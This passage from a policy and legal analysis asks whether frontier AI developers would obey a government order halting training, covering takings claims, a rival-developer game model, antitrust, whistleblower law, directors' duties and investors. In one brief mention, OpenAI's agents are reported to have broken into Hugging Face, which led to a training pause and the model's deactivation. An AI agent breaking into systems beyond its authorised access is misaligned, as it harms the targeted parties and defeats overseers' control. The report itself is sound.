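A developer seeking a large payment from the federal government for a taking has to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, normally within six years. That court can award money but generally can't suspend a halt order, so the developer would have to sue separately in a district court to resume training. The claims court can't hear a case if the developer already has a suit over the same facts pending elsewhere. A developer that first asked a district court to lift the halt might therefore have to finish that case before it could claim money.

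A developer that proved an official had no power to halt its run might lose its claim for compensation, because the government owes compensation only for actions it authorised. The claims court dismissed the landlords' suit over the eviction ban on this ground in 2022, after the Supreme Court had indicated that the ban was almost certainly unlawful.

The Federal Circuit reversed that decision, holding that an unlawful action can still be "authorized" if officials were acting within the general scope of their duties or carrying out a statute in good faith. In an earlier case, an agency refused drilling permits because it misread the law, and the court treated the refusal as authorized because interpreting that law was part of the agency's job. Lutnick's June order to Anthropic would probably pass this test, even if remote access to a model is not an export. An order that Congress had expressly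 forbidden would be less likely to pass. If the FRONTIER Act became law and a president bypassed its exclusive procedure, the developer would be unlikely to win compensation, although it would have an excellent case for an injunction.

This area of law is unsettled. The landlords' appeal established only that their claim could proceed, not that the government owed them money, as the takings law firm Marzulla Law points out. The full court declined to rehear the case by seven votes to three, and the Justice Department later stopped trying to reverse the ruling, according to the National Apartment Association's *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win*. A judge who agreed with the decision not to rehear the case wrote in the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025) that the question would "continue to linger" until the Supreme Court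 resolved it.

### A $20 billion loss under the three factors

Suppose a company worth $900 billion loses $20 billion, or about 2.2% of its value, because of a 90-day halt. To meet the Californian court's benchmark of 85%, it would have to lose $765 billion.

The developer would want the court to compare the loss with the value of the halted model alone. If the model would otherwise have been worth $25 billion, the loss would be 80% of its value, which is still below the benchmark. Courts also usually consider an owner's property as a whole, so the economic factor would strongly favour the government.

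The developer's expectations would depend on when it invested. If the order came without warning, the developer could argue, as the Californian businesses did, that nobody could have planned for it. That argument would be much weaker if Congress had already passed a law allowing halts when the run began. The government would also quote any executive who had called for such a law, as Amodei did in June.

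The character of the action would probably favour the government too, if officials had credible evidence of danger. A temporary order to prevent serious harm resembles the COVID-19 closures. The developer might have a stronger claim if officials halted its work for reasons unrelated to its model, such as freeing its chips for military use. It could then argue that the public should bear the cost, although the gold mine owners lost on similar facts. *TakeTok*, a 2025 comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, also concluded that the three factors don't require compensation for bans on foreign web services.

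Even a successful claim might recover only a fraction of the loss. If the idle chips would rent for $10 billion a year, 90 days of use would be worth about $2.5 billion, an eighth of the $20 billion loss. If the developer had a 10% chance of winning, its claim would be worth about $250 million on average, or 1.25% of the loss. The prospect of compensation therefore gives a developer very little reason to obey.

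### Paying developers by statute

Congress could make a halt faster by promising in advance to compensate developers. A developer that knew it would be paid would have less reason to fight the order. It would also have a harder time persuading a court to suspend the order, because guaranteed payment would weaken its claim of irreparable harm.

A payment scheme could also protect the statute. Musser notes that a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required disclosure of tobacco ingredients but had no mechanism for compensation. The Supreme Court, however, accepted the pesticide law, which required companies to take their claims to arbitration first. Musser is writing about trade secrets, but arbitration would be useful for a halt too, because arbitrators could value idle chips much faster than the courts decided the gold mine owners' claim.

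Congress has paid people affected by an emergency order before. During the pandemic eviction ban, it provided $46.55 billion in rental assistance, which was ultimately meant for landlords. But developers couldn't rely on Congress to do this after a halt, since it never paid the owners of the gold mines that the government closed during World War II.

The main objection to compensation is that the public would be paying companies to stop doing something dangerous. A developer that knew it would be paid might take more risks with its next model and might exaggerate its losses. Full compensation could also lead officials to wait for better evidence when they ought to act, since halting three developers might cost $60 billion if halting one cost $20 billion. A developer that cared mostly about reaching a more powerful model first might not comply for any realistic sum.

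Paying only for idle chips and staff would avoid some of these problems. Congress could make the money conditional on stopping promptly and allowing inspections, and refuse it to a developer that had hidden the danger. A developer whose chips rent for $10 billion a year would forfeit about $27 million for each day it kept training, nearly three times the FRONTIER Act's maximum daily fine for a single violation. Officials could withhold that money without first proving contempt.

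## Rival developers and compliance on condition that others stop

A halt harms a developer much more if its rivals can keep training. In 2026 the heads of the leading American developers backed limits on the whole industry, but their support is weak evidence of how any of them would respond to an order that named only their own company.

### What a delay costs

Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who criticised the limits on GPT-5.6, set out his objections in *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he argued that developers recoup a frontier model's training costs in the first few months of broad release, so every week of delay threatens their business. He predicted that the government's approach would "break the AI industry within three to six months". The restrictions on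 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both ended within three weeks, too soon to test this prediction. Ball was about to join OpenAI, though he said the views were his own.

A model's first months matter so much because a rival's newer model soon takes its customers. Suppose a model would lead the market for 180 days before a better one replaced it. If the government delays only that model by 60 days, the developer loses a third of its time in the lead. If the government delays every developer by 60 days, the replacement also arrives 60 days later and the model still leads for 180 days. The developer would pay for idle chips and wait two months longer for its revenue, but it wouldn't lose customers to a rival in the meantime.

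Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that companies have "extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast", so any check before release is likely to be rushed. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. Officials could then raise a problem before a launch date is close, when a delay would cost the company less.

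Investors don't always punish a delay. On November 30, Amodei revealed that Anthropic, by then a public company, had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters. But Anthropic had chosen this delay, and Amodei was also proposing a legal speed limit for its rivals. The shares might have fallen if Anthropic had been forced to halt while its rivals were free to keep training.

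### A game with two developers

A simple game shows how rivals and penalties interact. Developers A and B each decide whether to stop or continue training. The table gives invented payoffs for A, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0 | −8 |
| A continues | 10 | −2 |

Without a penalty, developer A does better by continuing, whether or not developer B stops. A gets 10 instead of 0 if B stops, and −2 instead of −8 if B continues. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get −2 each, although they would get 0 each if both stopped.

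Now suppose a developer that continues faces an expected penalty of P, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If B stops, A gets 10 − P by continuing and 0 by stopping, so it prefers to stop when P is above 10. If B continues, A gets −2 − P by continuing and −8 by stopping, so it prefers to stop when P is above 6. An expected penalty above 10 therefore makes stopping A's best choice whatever B does.

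When the expected penalty is between 6 and 10, each developer wants to continue only if the other stops. A moderate penalty might therefore stop one developer while the other takes the whole market.

The developers might value a joint stop more highly, perhaps because they fear an accident or because Congress has promised to pay them. If stopping together is worth 12 to each, A no longer gains by continuing while B stops, which is worth only 10. A needs a penalty to make it stop only when it expects B to continue, so a penalty above 6 is now enough to make stopping its best choice whatever B does.

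In this second version, A would stop even with no penalty for continuing if it was more than 75% sure that B would stop too. An expected penalty of 2 would lower that threshold to 50%. A government that can't impose large penalties could therefore get some of the same effect by helping developers verify that their rivals have stopped.

An order to both developers can make cheating more tempting than an order to only one. With the original numbers, if only A receives an order, B continues, and an expected penalty above 6 is enough to make A obey. If both receive it, each needs an expected penalty above 10, because a developer gains more by cheating when its rival obeys.

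An order that binds both developers also makes suing less attractive. If A has to stop alone, it gets −8, and it would get −2 if a court lifted the order, so winning is worth 6 points. If a court struck down an order that bound both developers, each would go from 0 to −2, so neither should want to win. Each would still want an exemption for itself, or a reading of the order that let it continue some work. So an order to one developer is more likely to end up in court, while an order to all of them would need better inspection.

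The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for a single violation is $10 million a day, or $450 million over a 45-day provisional order. If each point were worth $1 billion, that would be less than half a point. Most of the deterrence would have to come from prison for executives and the threat of losing the right to sell models.

Unlike the players in the game, real developers face each other again with every new model, so if one cheats, the others may refuse to stop with it next time. There are also more than two developers, and some are outside the United States.

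### What developers have asked for

In early June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote in an essay for the institute that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Clark told CNN he felt he was in a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). In the essay, Clark and Favaro argued that a company pausing alone would only change who was in front. In July, 1,171 AI company employees described the same competitive pressure in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

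Anthropic also published a framework for legislation in June. According to Quartz, the rules would apply to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and would cover their models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Independent evaluators would review tests for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The government could block or delay a dangerous deployment, and fines would depend on a company's global revenue.

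In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay he published with the framework, Amodei added that the government should be able to reverse a release. He wanted to confine the power to the four risks and protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But both documents were about deployment, and the developer asking most loudly for regulation had not yet asked for a power to stop training.

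The heads of the three largest developers also disagreed about who should make the decision. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body under government oversight, which would start with voluntary reviews. Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. A developer could support any of these and still regard an order from the Commerce Department as illegitimate.

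In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow down. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He proposed that companies in democracies then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Altman and Musk backed the call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), and Hassabis also supported it. By the end of the month, six AI companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

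In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further in November and proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training, though he still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days. The difference is a rough measure of how much Anthropic's restraint depends on its rivals.

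### Rivals' conduct in company safety policies

Developers had written similar conditions into their own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says that the company's adoption of its measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

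Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing if it lacked the safeguards a model required. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

These clauses are about voluntary safeguards, so they would not excuse a company from obeying a binding order. But they suggest that a developer's lawyers and executives would bring up rivals' conduct almost immediately. A company can also rewrite its policy whenever it likes, and Amodei has pointed out that voluntary frameworks are much easier to change than legislation.

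### Regulatory capture and Chinese developers

Critics suspect that the leading developers want rules that would protect them from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to an approval process that drug companies design to be so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

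Amodei replied to similar criticism from David Sacks and others in August, saying that the effect of regulation depends on its contents and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework's thresholds partly support his claim, since most start-ups would fall below them. But the rules would be harder on a company just reaching the threshold than on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which already have the necessary lawyers and security staff. They would also be difficult for developers that publish their weights, because nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded.

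The critics' argument matters here even if Amodei is sincere. A leading developer could sincerely fear an accident and also benefit from a halt that stopped everyone and so preserved its lead. Neither motive would make it welcome an order that stopped only its own work.

Even an order that bound every American company would not stop Chinese developers. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and the Anthropic Institute's conditions for a pause included the participation of developers in several countries. If Chinese developers were 180 days behind, a 60-day American halt would use up a third of the lead and a 180-day halt would use up all of it. This is a serious objection to a long halt but a much weaker one to a short halt, especially since the chip rule of November 2026 makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent the computing power they would need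 to catch up. An American developer could also raise the objection against almost any order, however dangerous its own model was.

### How well the statements predict obedience

By the end of September, Anthropic and OpenAI had each faced demands aimed at it alone, and each company's objection could have been predicted fairly well from its general position. Anthropic complained that Lutnick's order lacked a fair process, and OpenAI answered Florida's motion by asking for rules that applied to everyone. But Anthropic also obeyed the order, and the threat of prosecution explains that much better than the company's statements do.

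Voluntary delays are better evidence than essays because developers give something up when they delay. Anthropic postponed its pretraining run and OpenAI paused training its most capable models, so both can evidently bear an interruption of some weeks, but neither had to let an official decide when it could resume. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic would be the one deciding whether that was so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. An official who ordered a halt would presumably disagree with Anthropic about whether AI can be built safely.

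Musk's endorsement deserves less weight than Amodei's or Altman's, given his record at Tesla and X.

In a second article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that banks take the inspectors in their offices seriously because the government can punish them, and that no similar threat would back Amodei's outside evaluators. He is probably right that the threat of punishment matters more than a developer's promise. The developers' condition that others also stop is also unlikely to be met soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's November proposals. If Congress doesn't act, the first halt order is likely to name only one company, and developers have never said they would accept such an order.

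### Antitrust limits on agreeing to stop

American antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree among themselves to stop. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including deals between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a joint pause might fall into that category, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

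Safety might not be an accepted defence under antitrust law either. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused. State attorneys general could also sue even if federal officials approved of the pause.

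Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause and notify the others, which would then pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the arrangement is designed. If each company decided for itself, there would be no agreement and little risk. A formal contract would carry the most risk. An arrangement in which each developer signed separately with the same auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The notices, inspections and penalties that would make a pause credible would also be the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

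Developers already face a claim of this kind. Nine days after Amodei's September essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit alleging that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that harmed paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and chief executives' public praise for the same essay is weak evidence of one.

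AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

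Antitrust specialists also mostly oppose an exemption, but many think the agencies could help without one. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of anonymous expert answers, the most common view was that existing law is adequate and guidance would be useful. Several contributors suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One objected that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition against safety. The lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than the dispute over an exemption suggests.

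A binding order to all developers would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that stop when the law requires it are not conspiring. An informal request would not give them the same protection. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved. A government that wanted a halted developer's rivals to stop too would therefore do better to order them to stop than to ask, unless it could use the Defense Production Act's procedure for approving voluntary agreements.

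## Employees, investors and directors

An executive who wanted to defy a halt order would need engineers to keep the training run going, directors to allow it, and investors and suppliers to keep providing money and chips. Directors have the clearest reason to refuse, because Delaware law doesn't let them knowingly have the company break the law, even if doing so would be profitable. Employees are harder to predict. Many worry about how fast AI is advancing, but when OpenAI's staff forced the board to reverse its firing of CEO Sam Altman in 2023, they were trying to save the company.

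### What employees have signed

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI research might soon be automated and asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" it. A copy of the letter from that day lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Almost a quarter signed anonymously.

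The total had reached 1,224 a day later, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He also notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. That matters because Musk has the worst record of obeying orders, and few of his AI staff have publicly suggested that they would object if he defied one.

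The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signatories differed in their own comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI employee opposed stopping at all.

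Most of these people risked little by signing, since Amodei had signed too and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The letter also doesn't cover an order to just one company. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no developer was willing to stop alone, which is close to the argument a halted developer's lawyers would make.

Employees have also urged their companies to resist the government. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand people at the two companies signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. They wanted their employers to join Anthropic in refusing to loosen limits on military AI, but OpenAI supplied the Pentagon anyway. Staff who would welcome a halt for safety reasons might therefore oppose one they thought was political punishment.

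### What employees have said anonymously

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

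It is impossible to tell how many employees hold these views, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But those who did had less reason to please their employers than people signing a letter the employers supported.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to its delayed pretraining run. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A developer that had already decided to do so would lose almost nothing by obeying a ban on release, but an order that also covered training or internal use would hurt it.

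The publicly known pauses have come from management. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and cut off its researchers' access to it. There appears to be no public case of employees refusing to continue a frontier training run.

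### The 2023 revolt at OpenAI

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, most of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised them jobs. More than 700 employees soon signed. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

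The employees never had to carry out their threat, but it was believable because Microsoft had the money and computers for them to continue the same work. Many also had a financial interest in reversing the board's decision. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the decision put that sale in doubt.

| Episode | Kind of evidence | People involved | What they wanted |
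|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revolt, 2023 | Signed threat to leave, which worked | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Altman's return |
| Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Signed statement | Nearly 1,000 at Google and OpenAI | Resistance to the military's terms |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Signed statement, backed by employers | 1,224 after a day | Tools for a possible slowdown |
| Axios report, 2026 | Anonymous interviews | More than two dozen sources | Views differed, and some wanted training to stop |

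Employees would find a halt order harder to defeat than a board's decision. They could not force the government to resign, as they might directors, and continuing the halted training run at another company might also be illegal. But if the order named only one developer, they could leave for a rival that was still allowed to train. Executives might fight the order in court, or hurry to settle, partly to keep their best researchers.

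Employees could also leave a developer that defied an order. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and soon joined Anthropic. Such departures deprive a company of expertise, but they also leave it with fewer people likely to object to later decisions.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former frontier lab engineer, jhallard, imagines officials forcing Anthropic to retrain a model against its will. Staff would stop working late, a few senior researchers would leave, and the job would take twice as long. The scenario is a thought experiment, though it draws on some years inside a lab. Under a halt order, the same reluctance would help the government, because a developer defying the order would need its engineers' full effort.

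### Protection for employees who report defiance

California's main law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees.

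The law has two relevant gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a technician who noticed that a forbidden run was still going might not qualify. And because disobeying a halt order is not automatically a violation of SB 53, the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the run posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines much as the FRONTIER Act does.

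An older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, fills much of both gaps. It protects employees who tell a government agency or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a violation of a statute or regulation, and those who refuse to take part in a violation. Disobeying a federal court's order is a crime under federal statute, so an engineer who refused to keep the run going would have a strong claim. The protection is less certain if the order has no clear statute behind it, though a reasonable belief is enough even if mistaken.

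Under federal law, someone who gives trade secrets to officials in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation, is immune from trade secret liability. This would let an engineer hand over training logs. Employees of listed companies can also report suspected securities fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. A developer that secretly continued a run while telling investors it had stopped might well be committing securities fraud. The Treasury has a similar reward programme for reports of violations of emergency sanctions orders.

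None of these laws clearly protects someone who goes to the press first, as the people who exposed Uber's Greyball programme did. They mostly protect employees by letting them sue after being dismissed, which can take years. Still, an engineer who reported to the right official on the first day could alert the government well before a 45-day order expired.

SB 53 also makes it harder for directors to claim ignorance. It requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. But a quarterly report could arrive after a short halt had ended.

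### Why directors can't choose to break the law

Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, and so is OpenAI's main operating company. Directors of Delaware companies normally have wide freedom to make business decisions, even bad ones, because judges don't second-guess informed decisions made in good faith. This freedom doesn't extend to knowingly breaking the law. A director can't defend an illegal decision by showing that the expected profit exceeded the fine.

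The best-known statement of this rule came in a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company with a long record of safety violations that had lost 29 miners in an explosion. Leo Strine, a judge on Delaware's business court, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". He refused to block the company's sale, but thought shareholders had a plausible claim that Massey's directors and managers had knowingly put profit ahead of safety law.

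Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for a knowing violation of law. A company also can't reimburse an executive's criminal fine if the executive had reasonable cause to believe the conduct was illegal. These limits add to the risk that a judge would punish executives personally for contempt.

Directors can also be liable for ignoring warnings. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a Delaware judge let shareholders sue the directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million. A board that received a report of a concealed training run and did nothing would be in a similar position.

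The rule is weaker when the law is unclear. Directors who relied on a reasonable legal opinion that an order did not cover some experiment would not be knowingly breaking the law, even if a court later disagreed. Lawyers could sometimes reasonably give such an opinion about an agency order with a doubtful legal basis, but rarely about a court order, because the company has to obey a court order even if it is wrong. Directors can always vote to obey an order while challenging it in court.

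Enforcement is also uncertain. Shareholders usually have to bring these cases, and they need to show a loss. If defiance made the company more valuable and officials never punished it, shareholders would have little reason to sue.

xAI belongs to SpaceX, which is a Texas company. Texas law also leaves directors exposed for knowing violations, but it lets a listed company bar shareholders with less than 3% of its shares from suing on its behalf. At a company as large as SpaceX, that could exclude almost everyone.

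### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must consider more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's operating company, which a nonprofit foundation controls, has had the same legal form since October 2025.

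This status makes it safer for directors to accept an expensive halt, because they could tell an angry shareholder that they had weighed public safety against profit, as the law requires. But ordinary directors could already justify obeying a binding order, so the status matters more for requests and voluntary pauses. It doesn't let directors break the law for a good cause. A director who sincerely believed that humanity would be safer if Anthropic stayed ahead could use that belief to support a lawsuit, but not to approve an illegal run.

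Only a shareholder who owns at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a listed company, the threshold is $2 million worth of shares if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so even a small fund could sue. It would probably lose, because Delaware law protects an informed, disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would approve it.

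The choice of directors may matter more. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect most of its board. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a competent governance body rather than an AI safety body. If the directors wanted to obey an order and Amodei refused, they could replace him. OpenAI's board used the same power to fire Altman in 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days.

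### Investors who also supply the computers

Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4% when Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Nvidia, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC were among the other suppliers buying shares in a private sale at the same price. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, so the two companies can't make Anthropic's managers obey or contest a halt order.

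Amazon and Google have other ways to put pressure on Anthropic. They rent it chips and, along with Microsoft, resell its models. Sales through the three companies' cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon and Google would have reason to cut off a forbidden run, to avoid contempt of court and protect their own government contracts.

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses their computers. Spread evenly, the two commitments come to about $2.3 billion a month. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon and Google about $31 billion combined, more than a year of those payments. The two companies would therefore gain little from prolonging a dispute just to keep receiving the payments.

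Anthropic's largest shareholders, Google and Amazon, still might not take its side, because their interests differ from its own. Google sells the rival Gemini models, and a halt that applied only to Anthropic could bring Google new customers while reducing the value of its Anthropic shares. Amazon also sells its own models, and its report on Fable 5 led to the June order.

### Share listings and disclosure

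Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering, and SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Listing gives a company money to survive a halt, but it also lets investors react to bad news within minutes. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Employees who sold no more than that still have most of their holdings at risk in a fight with the government.

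Anthropic has warned investors about such a fight. In its prospectus, it described the June shutdown as something that could happen again (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warned of "political backlash" over its safety positions (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). Investors who bought shares after reading this would struggle to claim that the company's obeying another order surprised them.

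A publicly traded developer doesn't have to announce every government letter immediately, but it must disclose important legal proceedings in its regular reports, and its statements can't be misleading. Executives have to certify those reports, so concealing a forbidden training run would expose them to a fraud case as well as punishment for disobeying the order.

The filings could help the government too. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that people inside the company share this concern, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Officials defending a halt in court could quote this, and Anthropic could hardly dismiss it as marketing, because companies can be sued over false statements in a prospectus.

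### Why investors might want both a settlement and a lawsuit

During the June shutdown, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that he expected Anthropic and the administration to make up within 48 hours and then clash again six weeks later. The settlement took more than two weeks, but investors had good reason to want one quickly, because uncertainty can lower a company's value even if it is likely to win in court. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might also lead some investors to discount the shares.

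The same investors have given developers enough money for a long legal fight. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, before the public offering. A legal bill of $100 million would be less than 0.1% of that. The industry's backers also pay for lobbying and campaigning. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have funded Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

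Lenders want developers to obey a halt order more strongly than shareholders do, because lenders don't share in the profit if a developer defies the order and beats its rivals. Much of their money goes to companies that build data centres and repay the loans from rent. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that banks were preparing about $38 billion of loans for sites in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle would use to serve OpenAI. Loan contracts commonly require the borrower to obey the law, and large unpaid fines can put a borrower in default. A developer that owed a contempt fine that kept doubling would also have less money left for rent.

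If a halt lasted long enough, lenders who had wanted a quick settlement might support a lawsuit to get training restarted. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and the company would owe many of those payments while its training chips sat idle. The minimum payments to Amazon and Google alone would come to about $7 billion over 90 days and $14 billion over 180. Anthropic could use some of the chips to serve customers instead, but it would have fewer customers if its models fell behind.
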